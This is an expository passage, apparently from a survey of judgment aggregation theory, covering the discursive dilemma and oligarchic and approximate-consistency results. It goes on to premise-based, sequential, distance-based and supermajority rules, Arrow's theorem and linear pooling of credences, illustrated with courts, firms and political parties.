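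That court never contradicts itself, but it is strongly biased towards "no". With three judges, the unanimity requirement overrules a majority on at least one question in 39 of the 64 possible profiles, whereas majority voting produces a contradiction in only six. Reversing the bias by accepting any proposition that gets one vote would not work either, because Judge A could establish the contract and Judge B the breach, and the court would then have to award damages that no judge supported.

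The bias no longer guarantees consistent judgments once the judges also vote on the legal rule. Suppose the court accepts the rule if at least one judge does, and still requires unanimity for everything else. All three judges accept that there was a contract and a breach. A and B also accept the rule and damages, but C thinks the law requires something more and rejects both. The court then accepts the contract, the breach and the rule but refuses damages, which is a contradiction. If the court requires unanimity for the rule as well, it will reject all four propositions whenever the judges are divided on each of them. That is also a contradiction, because the rule holds whenever there is no contract and no damages are due.

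Oligarchies limit what the impossibility theorems can show about groups in general. On the agenda of contract, breach and damages, a court that requires unanimity is complete and consistent and treats its judges equally, yet its judgment on damages depends only on how each judge voted on damages. So some rational groups' judgments do follow from their members' judgments one proposition at a time. To argue that a particular group's judgments do not, one must either show that its agenda is path-connected or give a reason why it cannot live with a rule that favours rejection. The second is often easy, since a company board that acted only on unanimous proposals might never act. The first becomes more likely as a group takes on more connected questions. In the court's case, adding one proposition, the legal rule, was enough.

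A group that is willing to leave questions open has more room. According to Mongin, if the group's judgments need only be consistent and deductively closed, then on agendas that meet Dokow and Holzman's conditions oligarchies take the place of dictatorships. These oligarchies accept what all their members accept and have no view on anything else. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, prove a related result about vague language. People can draw the line for "bald" in different places, and supervaluationism is the view that a sentence is true overall only if it is true wherever one draws the line. They treat each way of drawing it like a voter. On any agenda with at least two unsettled questions that contains the negations and conjunctions of all its propositions, unanimity is the only method that

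- gives a deductively closed result for every profile,
- respects complete agreement,
- satisfies independence, and
- gives every voter some influence.

They describe independence as a form of supervenience, in which the overall truth of a sentence depends only on its truth from each perspective. Their theorem shows that a group can meet this requirement even on a very rich agenda if it takes no view whenever one member dissents. In the contract case, a court following this rule would accept the law but reach no verdict.

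### Beyond ordinary logic

The earliest theorems concerned propositions built with "and", "or", "if" and "not". Dietrich later showed that the theory needs only a few general properties of logical inference, so the canonical theorem also covers logics with quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and many logics of obligation, knowledge and necessity. Mongin considers the most restrictive of these properties to be that adding premises never cancels a conclusion. Inductive reasoning lacks this property. A person who has seen only black ravens may infer that all ravens are black, and must withdraw the inference on seeing a white one. Much of what committees do is inductive reasoning, which the general theorem does not cover, although other researchers have studied logics for it separately.

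Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, ask whether a group can avoid impossibility by voting on modal propositions instead of plain facts. Modal logic adds operators such as "necessarily" and "possibly". On the possible-worlds interpretation, "necessarily *p*" is true at a world if *p* is true at every world accessible from it. Nagai and Ono build an agenda from a single proposition *p* by repeating "necessarily", so that the group votes on whether *p* is necessary, whether it is necessarily necessary, and so on.

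The smallest case that their theorem covers shows otherwise. Four worlds, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring in which only the next world is accessible from each. Worlds 0 and 1 are accessible from a separate starting world. At the starting world, "necessarily *p*" means that *p* is true at worlds 0 and 1. With two "necessarily"s it means that *p* is true at 1 and 2, with three at 2 and 3, and with four at 3 and 0. If the first and third statements are true, *p* is true everywhere on the ring, so the second statement is true too. The contract case can now recur. One member accepts all four statements, another only the first, and another only the third. Majorities accept the first and third, but a majority rejects the second.

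Nagai and Ono prove that only dictatorships satisfy unanimity preservation and a condition they call positive-negative neutrality. Under this condition, if the people who accept a proposition in one profile are the same as those who accept its negation in another, the group must treat the proposition in the first profile as it treats the negation in the second. This is stronger than independence. On the ring, a group that accepts a statement if all its members do and otherwise accepts its negation is always consistent, because in effect it believes that *p* is true at exactly those worlds where every member thinks so. This rule satisfies independence and preserves unanimity, but it favours negations, which positive-negative neutrality forbids. The result therefore shows that the meaning of "necessarily" can create the connections that defeat majority voting, but not that independence and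 unanimity preservation alone lead to dictatorship on this agenda.

### Rules that fail only rarely

A rule that gave inconsistent judgments on one profile in a million would be good enough for most groups. Nehama investigated whether new rules become available if a rule may violate consistency or independence on a small share of profiles. Nehama assumes that members form their opinions independently and that every consistent judgment set is equally likely. Suppose a group of *n* members judges *P*, *Q* and "*P* and *Q*", and its rule fails on a share of profiles below *Kε*⁴/*n*², where *K* is a fixed constant and *ε* is any small number. Then the rule either agrees with some oligarchy on all but a share *ε* of the profiles, or rejects one of the premises on all but a share *ε* of them.

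The *n*² in the bound makes this result of little use for large groups. The permitted share of failures is 10,000 times smaller for a group of 1,000 than for a group of ten. Nehama left open whether the bound had to depend on the size of the group. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) proved in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* that it does not, at least for rules that count the votes on all three propositions in the same way. For any chosen distance from an oligarchy or a fixed answer, there is a failure rate, the same for groups of every size, below which the rule must lie within that distance.

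When all profiles are equally likely, the share on which majority voting contradicts itself rises with the size of the group and approaches 25 percent. In a very large group, *P* and *Q* both win majorities about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the members accept both, so the majority rejects their conjunction. Other democratic rules cannot do much better. In *Approximate Polymorphisms*, Chase, Filmus and colleagues (2021) showed that if a rule treats the three propositions alike and is consistent on more than about 81.5 percent of profiles, its results must correlate with a fixed answer or with the votes of a few members.

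Chase and colleagues also extended the 2019 result to every agenda in which the premises are logically unconnected and settle the conclusion. They found an exception when the conclusion is "not both" or "neither". Suppose the agenda is *P*, *Q* and "not both *P* and *Q*", and the rule gives two members special powers. A proposition accepted by at most 60 percent of the group passes only if both of these members accept it, and one accepted by more than 60 percent passes if either of them does. In a large group with random opinions, about half the members accept each premise and about three quarters accept the conclusion, so the rule nearly always requires both votes for a premise and one for the conclusion. The results are then consistent, but no rule that is *always* consistent and counts the votes on all three propositions in the same way comes close to this one. The exception hardly avoids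 oligarchy, since two people still decide everything.

Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, removed the exception by letting each proposition have its own way of counting votes. They proved that on any yes-or-no agenda, a rule that is almost always consistent is close to one that is always consistent, whatever the number of members. Opinions need not be equally likely, as long as every consistent judgment set has some chance of occurring. However, the proof gives an extremely poor estimate of how rare inconsistency must be. The estimate shrinks like one divided by a tower of repeated exponentials, so the theorem gives no practical guidance about a committee that contradicts itself 1 percent of the time.

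A rule can preserve unanimity and be close to an always consistent rule without being close to a dictatorship. Filmus gives an example in which a group sorts objects into categories, and the same approach works for yes-or-no questions. The group has a fixed, consistent set of answers and departs from one only when all its members agree on the opposite. In a large group with independent opinions, that almost never happens, so the group almost never contradicts itself, even though no member is a dictator and the members' views hardly affect the outcome.

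All these results assume that members form their opinions independently. Nehama calls the further assumption that all opinions are equally likely "certainly unrealistic", and notes that for any rule there is some distribution of profiles on which it never fails. If members' views cluster enough, majority voting may almost never produce a contradiction, even though it is not close to an oligarchy or to a rule that always gives the same answer.

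## Decision rules that keep a group consistent

Every rule that guarantees consistent judgments gives up something that proposition-wise majority voting provides. List and Pettit identify six ways to escape their theorem, each of which relaxes one of its requirements: universal domain, anonymity, systematicity, completeness, consistency and deductive closure. They reject relaxing the last two, because a group that endorsed contradictions, or accepted premises but ignored what follows from them, could hardly use its judgments to guide its actions. The other four correspond to things groups already do, such as settling one question before another, waiting for broad agreement or leaving hard cases to a chair.

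### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

In List and Pettit's example, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise for a guard against electrocution, and they vote as follows.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
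| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the premise-based procedure, the chair takes a show of hands on each of the first three questions. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the firm gives up the pay rise, even though all three members would have voted against the sacrifice itself. The procedure does not satisfy systematicity.

Such extreme cases are rare if every combination of answers is equally likely. Three workers can answer three questions in 512 ways. In 42 of these, the procedure adopts a sacrifice that most of the workers reject, and all three reject it in only six.

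Premise-based voting also favours one outcome in a predictable way. When a conclusion requires several premises at once, the procedure accepts it whenever a majority does, and sometimes when a majority does not. When any one of several premises is enough, the procedure rejects the conclusion whenever a majority does, and sometimes when a majority accepts it. Pettit gives the example of three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two judges favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it, so premise-based voting denies the appellant a retrial, whereas it helps the plaintiff in the contract case.

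The consistency of premise-based voting depends on the choice of premises. Dietrich (2006) proved in *Judgment Aggregation: (Im)possibility Theorems* that it always gives consistent judgments when the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible. If the premises also settle every other question on the agenda, its judgments are complete. Under both conditions, in a group with an odd number of members, it is the only rule that works for every profile of individual judgments, treats members equally, always gives complete and consistent judgments, and decides every premise by the same method, under which extra support never hurts a premise.

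This result is a strong recommendation once a group has chosen its premises, but it doesn't help the group choose them. Dietrich shows how much the choice matters with a version of the divided government. One third of the ministers believe that the country can afford a deficit and should spend more on education. Another third believe that it can afford a deficit but should not spend more, and the rest reject both propositions. If the cabinet votes on those two propositions, it accepts that the country can afford a deficit and rejects spending more. Suppose an agenda-setter replaces the second proposition with "we should spend more on education if and only if we can afford a deficit". The first and last thirds accept this, so it passes. The deficit proposition also passes, and together the two commit the cabinet to spending more.

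No minister has changed their mind, and the two pairs of propositions are equivalent as agendas, because a full set of answers to either pair settles the other. To prevent such rewording from reversing a decision, a group could judge each complete combination of answers as a single proposal, based only on which members hold exactly that combination. Dietrich proved that on any agenda with at least two propositions that are not trivially related, the only such rules that always give complete and consistent judgments are dictatorships and rules that give the same answer whatever the members think. This is true even when the propositions have no logical connection.

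The conclusion-based procedure gives up completeness. The workers vote only on the sacrifice, which they reject unanimously, so the firm forms no view on the danger, the guard or the cost. The decision suits everyone, but the firm has no reason of its own for it, since each worker has a reason that the other two reject.

Pettit grants that many groups work this way, borrowing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's phrase "incompletely theorized" for agreements that people support for different reasons. This is harmless for a single decision that nobody has to defend, but connected decisions made this way may contradict one another.

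### Settling questions in order

List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will raise defence spending, each time by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut its other spending. Suppose that it cannot do the first two without the third, and that its three members hold these views:

| | Cut taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Cut other spending? |
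|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's positions are consistent, but the majority's positions can't all be carried out together. If the party treats its earlier announcements as binding, it has to cut other spending in September, although two of its three members object. If it had decided about other spending before defence, it would have promised the tax cut, refused to cut other spending and then had to refuse the defence increase. In each of the six possible orders, the party overrules the majority on whichever question comes last.

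| Last question | The party's programme | Whose view it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Other spending | Tax cut, more for defence, cuts elsewhere | Member 1 |
| Defence spending | Tax cut only | Member 2 |
| Taxes | More for defence only | Member 3 |

Whoever draws up the timetable therefore chooses which member's programme the party adopts.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) analysed this method in general. The group takes the propositions one at a time. If those it has already accepted entail an answer to the next one, it adopts that answer, and otherwise it follows the majority. The result is always consistent because the group never accepts anything that contradicts its earlier judgments. This rule is called the sequential priority procedure, and the premise-based procedure is the special case in which the premises come first. The sequential priority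 procedure gives up independence, since the party's judgment on defence depends on how its members voted about taxes.

The order of voting can even produce a result that everyone opposes. In List's example, a government of three must raise taxes if it raises spending on education, health and defence together. Each minister wants to raise spending on a different two of the three, and none wants higher taxes. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the increase, accepts more spending on education and health, and then has to reject more for defence. If it votes on taxes last, it accepts all three spending increases and then has to raise taxes, which every minister opposes.

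List proved that the order in which a group considers propositions can change its answer on one of them exactly when some of the majority's judgments entail that proposition and others entail its negation. If the group must answer every question, no method that decides each proposition by the votes on it and treats members equally can make the outcome independent of the order for every combination of members' judgments. Whoever sets the order therefore has power over the outcome, and members may gain by misreporting their views on early questions.

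The same influence can affect a single person. List imagines someone inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that national service would reduce youth crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. This person concludes that national service is unjustified if they start from freedom, but justified if they start from crime. A person can remove the inconsistency by thinking more carefully, but the party still has the problem even though each of its members has already thought carefully.

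Dependence on order is sometimes justified. In *Judgment Aggregation: A Short Introduction* (2012), List points out that some propositions have a higher status than others, as a constitution does over ordinary laws. A court that follows precedent also deliberately treats earlier decisions as binding, so that people can rely on them. The order is much harder to defend when it reflects only when questions happened to come up. The party could equally keep its September vote and reconsider one of its earlier promises, but it would then need a way to decide which.

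### Choosing the closest consistent view

A distance-based rule compares every consistent judgment set the group could adopt with the members' own judgment sets and chooses the one that differs from them least, without ranking the questions. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two judgment sets differ. Pigozzi introduced such rules to judgment aggregation in 2006, drawing on work in computer science on merging conflicting sets of beliefs.

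In the contract case, the law allows four judgment sets. Judge A accepts only the contract, Judge B accepts only the breach, and Judge C accepts both and therefore liability.

| Possible judgments of the court | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
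| Contract, breach, liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The rule excludes only the last option, so the court needs a tie-break to choose among its three judges' views. Two of the judges would clear the defendant and one would not, so the tie-break decides the case.

Larger groups can often avoid a tie. The total distance is the number of individual votes that the group goes against, so the rule overturns the majorities with the smallest combined margin. Suppose that two of seven judges accept both the contract and the breach, three accept only the contract and two accept only the breach. The majority is 5–2 for the contract, 4–3 for the breach and 5–2 against liability. The rule overturns the majority on the breach, which is the narrowest, and the court finds that there was a contract but no breach. The defendant wins because there was no breach,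 whereas premise-based voting would have made the defendant liable.

In the workers' firm, accepting all three premises and the sacrifice has a total distance of 6, while rejecting the sacrifice and one of the premises has a total distance of 4. The rule therefore rejects the sacrifice, which all the workers oppose, but leaves a three-way tie over which premise to reject.

As List observes, distance-based rules drop independence but can still treat all propositions equally. They adopt the majority's judgments when those are consistent. However, the outcome depends on which propositions are on the agenda. Suppose the three judges also vote on whether the defendant must pay damages, which they treat as equivalent to liability. The views of A and B then each have a total distance of 5, while C's view and the rejection of everything each have 6. The defendant wins because the agenda now counts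 the verdict twice. Anyone who adopts such a rule has to decide which questions are distinct and how much each should count, and those decisions bring back some of the ranking that the rule was meant to avoid.

Distance-based rules are also hard to compute. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) compares how the work required by three kinds of rule grows with the size of the problem. Rules that require a fixed number of votes, including majority voting, only involve counting. Premise-based voting, with the simplest propositions on the agenda as premises, involves counting the votes and then checking whether each conclusion is true given the results. Both take at most polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

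A distance-based rule has to search through the consistent judgment sets. With 20 unconnected premises there are more than a million of these, and with 40 there are about 1.1 trillion. Endriss and colleagues shorten the search by asking whether any consistent judgment set has a total distance of at most *K*. Each answer halves the range of possible values of *K*, until only the smallest distance remains. They then ask whether a set at that distance contains the propositions of interest. Each of these questions is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find.

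Endriss and colleagues proved that computing the outcome of the distance-based rule is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ, so nobody can expect to find a fundamentally better method. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer could solve in polynomial time with a device that instantly answered NP questions, if the number of questions grew only logarithmically with the size of the problem. They proved the hardness by reducing the Kemeny rule, an election rule already known to be this hard, to the distance-based rule.

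These results concern the worst case. A court with three questions can work out its four totals by hand. For larger problems, Endriss and colleagues wrote the question about *K* as linear inequalities over whole numbers, which standard software can handle. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) calls judgment aggregation computationally demanding but adds that this should not discourage anyone, since researchers have found good optimization methods for many other demanding problems in logic.

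A group that prefers simpler rules may face a hard computation earlier on, because deciding whether an arbitrary agenda is safe for majority voting, meaning that no profile can produce a contradiction, is also highly intractable. A group that wants to use complicated premises may therefore find it difficult to check that they are suitable. Under the premise-based procedure, working out whether a member could gain by misreporting is also NP-complete, but Endriss and colleagues warn against relying on such results to prevent manipulation in practice.

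### Requiring more than a majority

A group can decline to form a judgment unless enough members support it, rather than overrule majorities. List and Pettit report List's proof that a group voting on *k* propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, always reaches consistent judgments if it accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support.

Suppose the group accepts some of these propositions. There are at most *k* of them, and fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each one, so the members who reject at least one cannot make up the whole group. At least one member must therefore accept them all. Since that member's judgments are consistent, the propositions the group accepts are consistent too.

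With three questions the threshold is two thirds, and with ten it is 90 percent. List later gave a version, often much less demanding, in which *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. So more than two thirds is enough for a group with ten questions if no irreducible contradiction among them involves more than three propositions. The workers' firm needs more than three quarters, because its contradiction involves all three premises and the refusal of the sacrifice.

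A rule that accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of the members support it satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity, but it does not guarantee that the group's judgments are complete. In the contract case, more than two thirds of three judges means all three. No proposition has unanimous support, so the court accepts none.

Deductive closure can also fail. Suppose that in a panel of ten, four members accept both the contract and the breach, three accept only the contract, and three accept only the breach. Seven members accept the contract and seven accept the breach, so the panel accepts both. But only four accept liability and six reject it, and neither number is enough for the panel to take a view on liability. The panel could restore closure by accepting whatever follows from its judgments, but it would then hold the defendant liable although six members reject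 liability, and the rule would no longer be systematic.

In practice, the (*k* − 1)/*k* rule can lead to stalemate. Any 1/*k* of the members can block a judgment, so a tenth of the group is enough when there are ten unrestricted questions. List suggests that bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council and the EU's Council of Ministers, may be willing to accept this. List and Pettit think that most groups could not, because they would be unable to get anything done. Stalemate is less of a problem when there is a reasonable default. A court that accepts nothing can still dismiss the claim, but a government that accepts nothing still has to set some level of tax.

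### When members line up along one dimension

A group can keep majority voting on every proposition if its members disagree in an orderly way. List calls a profile unidimensionally aligned if one can arrange the members in a single line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side and everyone who rejects it stands on the other. List's example returns to the government that can raise all three kinds of spending only by raising taxes. Five members stand in a line from the biggest spender to the smallest:

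| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More for education? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| More for health? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| More for defence? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Higher taxes? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The majority agrees with Member 3 on every question. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the middle member, because any majority that runs unbroken from one end of the line includes that member. The majority's judgments are therefore those of the median member, and they are consistent because the median member's are. With an even number of members, the group accepts whatever the two middle members both accept and is tied where they disagree. The order of voting does not matter, so agenda-setters cannot control the outcome.

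The three judges in the contract case cannot line up in this way. A and C accept the contract and B does not, so B has to stand at one end. A is likewise alone on the breach, and C on liability, so they also have to stand at the ends, but a line has only two.

Alignment is sufficient but not necessary for majority judgments to be consistent. They are also consistent if every minimally inconsistent set on the agenda contains two propositions that no member accepts together. Any two majorities share at least one member, so those two propositions cannot both win majorities. For example, the court's majority judgments would be consistent if every judge who found a valid contract also found a breach, even if the judges disagreed about everything else.

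This solution gives up universal domain, and its weakness is that a group cannot simply decide that its members' views will fit the pattern. Forbidding members to express views that break the pattern would be coercive, so the group can only hope that the pattern appears or try to bring it about. List argues that it is enough for discussion to make members agree on what the dispute is about, even if they still disagree on the answers. For example, they might agree on how far left or right each proposal is, with support for each proposal turning into opposition at its own point on that line.

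That is plausible for a legislature whose parties have argued over taxes and spending for decades. It is less plausible if the agenda also covers religion or foreign policy, because a single line has to fit all the connected questions. List and Pettit cite Sunstein's work on group polarization as a reason to doubt that discussion brings views together. A group that relies on alignment therefore needs another rule in case its members' views don't align.

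### Letting one person decide

Delegation gives up anonymity. If the firm lets one worker decide all four questions, its judgments are as consistent as that worker's, whatever the others think. List and Pettit suggest that many corporate bodies implicitly give their directors the authority to keep the body from contradicting itself.

A group can limit the delegate's authority by voting by majority on each proposition and calling on the delegate only when the results are inconsistent. The delegate then chooses which majority to overrule. This arrangement also violates systematicity, but it leaves the members in charge most of the time. List and Pettit add that the group can allow appeals, and that even the directors of a company may face a revolt by shareholders.

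How much the group gives up by delegating depends on how often the delegate has to act and how easily the others can reverse the decision. A small committee can contradict itself just as the whole group did if its members vote on each question, so delegating to one does not guarantee consistency.

### Straw votes

All these rules fix in advance how the group will respond to an inconsistency. In their book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a less mechanical method, the straw-vote procedure. When a new question comes up, the members take a provisional vote and check whether the result is consistent with what the group already accepts. If it is, the group adopts the result. If not, the members work out which judgments they could change to restore consistency, discuss these options and vote on them.

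In September, the party's straw vote would go against cutting other spending. The members would see that this conflicts with their earlier announcements, and that they could drop the tax cut, drop the defence increase or accept the spending cuts. The sequential priority procedure would have imposed the spending cuts automatically.

List and Pettit prefer methods of this kind to a fixed premise-based rule for two reasons. First, a group cannot sort all its future questions into premises and conclusions, because the same proposition may be a conclusion in one discussion and a premise in the next. Second, a premise-based rule allows reasoning in only one direction, so a firm bound by it cannot reconsider its premises, even when everyone in it opposes the sacrifice that follows from them. With a straw vote, the workers would notice the conflict, keep the pay rise and ask which of their three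 premises was wrong.

Kornhauser and Sager's metavote resembles a straw vote, but it lets a court choose only between premise-based and conclusion-based voting, whereas a straw vote also lets the court give up one particular premise.

The result of the straw-vote procedure depends on what the members say to one another as well as on the judgments they start with, so it is not an aggregation rule in the formal sense. Unless discussion changes someone's mind, the group still has to overrule a majority on some question. The procedure's flexibility can also hurt outsiders who relied on an earlier announcement, since the party may now withdraw its tax cut.

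The vote on the options can also end in a tie. In the party's case, each of the three options matches one member's own programme, so the first vote would split three ways. The members would then have to find a second choice that two of them could accept, or ask someone else to break the tie. Slavkovik observes that outside the courts, people seem to prefer to talk until they reach a consensus "one way or another", not necessarily by fair and democratic means.

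## Group preferences, goals and degrees of belief

To act, a group needs preferences among outcomes and degrees of belief as well as yes-or-no judgments. The impossibility theorems apply to group preferences almost unchanged. Degrees of belief are different, because a group can average its members' degrees of belief in each proposition separately and stay coherent. But contradictions can return when the group converts those averages into yes-or-no beliefs, and another conflict can arise when its members disagree about both the facts and the value of the outcomes.

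### Rankings as judgments

Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can be cyclic even when no voter's preferences are. Suppose the three workers who own a firm have to rank three uses for a surplus: higher pay (*x*), safer equipment (*y*) and new machines (*z*). Worker 1 ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, Worker 2 ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and Worker 3 ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Majorities then prefer pay to safety, safety to machines, and machines to pay. Whichever use the firm chooses, two of the three workers would prefer the same alternative.

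In an article of 2004, List and Pettit rewrote the cycle as a set of judgments:

| | *x* better than *y*? | *y* better than *z*? | *x* better than *z*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Transitivity requires anyone who ranks pay above safety and safety above machines to rank pay above machines too. Each worker's answers satisfy this requirement, but the majority's answers violate it. Transitivity constrains the workers as the law of contract constrains the three judges, and the pattern of answers is the same in both cases. The three workers can rank the options in 216 ways, and 12 of these, about 6 percent, produce a cycle. The judges' problem is slightly more common, at 9 percent for contract, breach and liability.

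### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. No such rule always gives a complete and transitive ranking while satisfying four conditions, each of which has a counterpart for judgments:

| Arrow's condition | What it requires | Counterpart for judgments |
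|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of individual rankings | Universal domain |
| Weak Pareto principle | If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group | Unanimity preservation |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how the members rank *x* and *y* | Independence |
| Non-dictatorship | No member's ranking always becomes the group's | Non-dictatorship |

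Dietrich and List (2005) used these parallels in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* to derive Arrow's theorem from the canonical theorem about judgments. They only had to show that an agenda of propositions of the form "*x* is better than *y*" is path-connected and even-number negatable.

A chain of three conditional entailments leads from "*x* is better than *y*" to its opposite. Given that *y* is better than *z*, "*x* is better than *y*" entails "*x* is better than *z*". Given that *y* is better than *x*, "*x* is better than *z*" entails "*y* is better than *z*". Given that *z* is better than *x*, "*y* is better than *z*" entails "*y* is better than *x*". Similar chains connect all the other rankings. The agenda is also even-number negatable, because reversing the first two members of the circular set "*x* is better than *y*", "*y* is better than *z*" and "*z* is better than *x*"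 produces the consistent ranking *z*, *y*, *x*.

Decisive sets then extend their control and shrink to one person, as they do on the court's agenda. Suppose the workers who are decisive for *x* over *y* rank the options in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, while everyone else ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. The firm prefers *x* to *y* because those workers are decisive, and *y* to *z* because everybody does. It must therefore prefer *x* to *z*, although only the decisive workers do.

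Dietrich and List's derivation covers only strict preferences, which exclude ties between options. If members can be indifferent, the conditions on judgments become stronger than Arrow's, so the same method gives a slightly weaker theorem. Mongin describes two ways to recover the full result but thinks economists may find them "disappointingly roundabout". The derivation also leaves out how strongly anyone prefers one option to another.

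A more philosophical objection is that a preference is a desire, not a belief about what is better. Dietrich and List answer that one can read the propositions as statements about what the *group* prefers, and each member's judgment set as the statements that the member wants to be true. The proof stays the same, so the theorem limits what a group can want whether or not wanting is a kind of judgment.

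Converting judgments into preferences is harder. One could treat each complete judgment set as an option, but a judge's own set reveals only that judge's favourite. List and Pettit show why the rest of the ranking matters. Suppose Judges A and C each rank B's view second, after their own, and everyone ranks "no contract and no breach" last. A majority then prefers B's view, that there was a breach but no contract, to each of the alternatives. Majority voting on whole judgment sets therefore gives a clear winner, even though voting on each question separately gives a contradiction.

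List and Pettit trace the two paradoxes to a common source, drawing on work by the mathematician Donald Saari. Under independence and anonymity, a rule can depend only on how many members accept each proposition. In the firm's case, two workers accept that *x* is better than *y*, two that *y* is better than *z*, and one that *x* is better than *z*. The totals would be the same if two workers preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, which is circular, and the third had the opposite preferences. Such a rule therefore cannot distinguish consistent members from inconsistent ones, so it can hardly guarantee a consistent result. List and Pettit say this may explain why the paradoxes occur, or it may show that independence was a bad requirement.

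Groups that give up independence can rank their options consistently. The Borda count, for example, gives an option more points the higher each member ranks it. Suppose first place earns two points and second place one, and three of five members rank the options *x*, *y*, *z* while the other two rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Then *y* wins with 7 points, against 6 for *x* and 2 for *z*. Without *z*, *x* would beat *y* by three votes to two, so whoever proposes *z* changes the winner even though no member ranks *z* first.

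### Averaging degrees of belief

The obvious way to combine credences is to average them, perhaps giving some members more weight than others. This is linear pooling. If *P*₁(*A*), …, *P*ₙ(*A*) are the members' credences in a proposition *A*, the group's credence is

*P*(*A*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*A*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*A*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*A*),

where the weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ are fixed, none is negative, and they add up to 1. The rule satisfies independence, since working out the group's credence in *A* requires only the members' credences in *A*. The result is also coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability. If every member's credences in *A* and not-*A* add up to 1, for instance, so do the averages.

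Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, proved around 1980 that linear pooling is the only method that satisfies both independence and unanimity preservation when there are more than two possible states of the world (Dietrich and List 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*). Unanimity preservation means that if all members have the same credence in every proposition, the group adopts those credences. Similar conditions leave only dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments on a richly connected agenda, but for credences they allow any division of the weights among members, including an equal one.

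Their theorem assumes that the group assigns a credence to every combination of the propositions it considers. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier result of Dietrich and List to give a version for smaller agendas. This version requires a somewhat stronger unanimity condition, which also covers certainties that members share but have not revealed. It applies to any agenda with more than four propositions that are neither logically true nor logically false, as long as those propositions don't form a single chain in which each implies the next. The court's agenda of contract, breach and liability, with their negations, qualifies.

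A rational group's degrees of belief can therefore be a simple function of its members' degrees of belief in the same propositions, with every member counting equally. The impossibility theorems for judgments do not carry over to groups whose opinions are degrees of belief.

Suppose each of the three judges has a credence of 0.9 in a premise they accept and 0.2 in one they reject, and treats the two premises as probabilistically independent, so that learning one would not change their credence in the other. A judge's credence in liability is then the product of their credences in the two premises.

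| | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Judge B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Judge C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The averages are coherent, because if two propositions each have a probability of 0.67, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.33 to 0.67. But a court has to reach a verdict. If it accepts every proposition with an average credence above 0.5, it finds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable, which is the original contradiction.

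A single judge can contradict themselves under the same rule. If they have a credence of 0.67 in each premise and treat the premises as independent, their credence in liability is 0.44. Philosophers know this problem from the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a person can be 99.9 percent sure that any given ticket will lose, but cannot consistently believe that every ticket will lose.

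As with votes, a threshold above two thirds would keep the court consistent, but none of the averages is that high (the one for "not liable" is 0.61), so the court would believe nothing. Deductive closure can also fail, since two independent premises with credences of 0.8 can pass such a threshold while their conjunction, at 0.64, does not.

### From credences to beliefs

Setting the thresholds differently would not solve the problem. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, consider every rule that turns the members' credences into yes-or-no beliefs for the group. They require the rule to work for all coherent credences, satisfy independence, and produce deductively closed beliefs. The group must also believe everything its members are all certain of, and nothing to which they all give a credence of zero.

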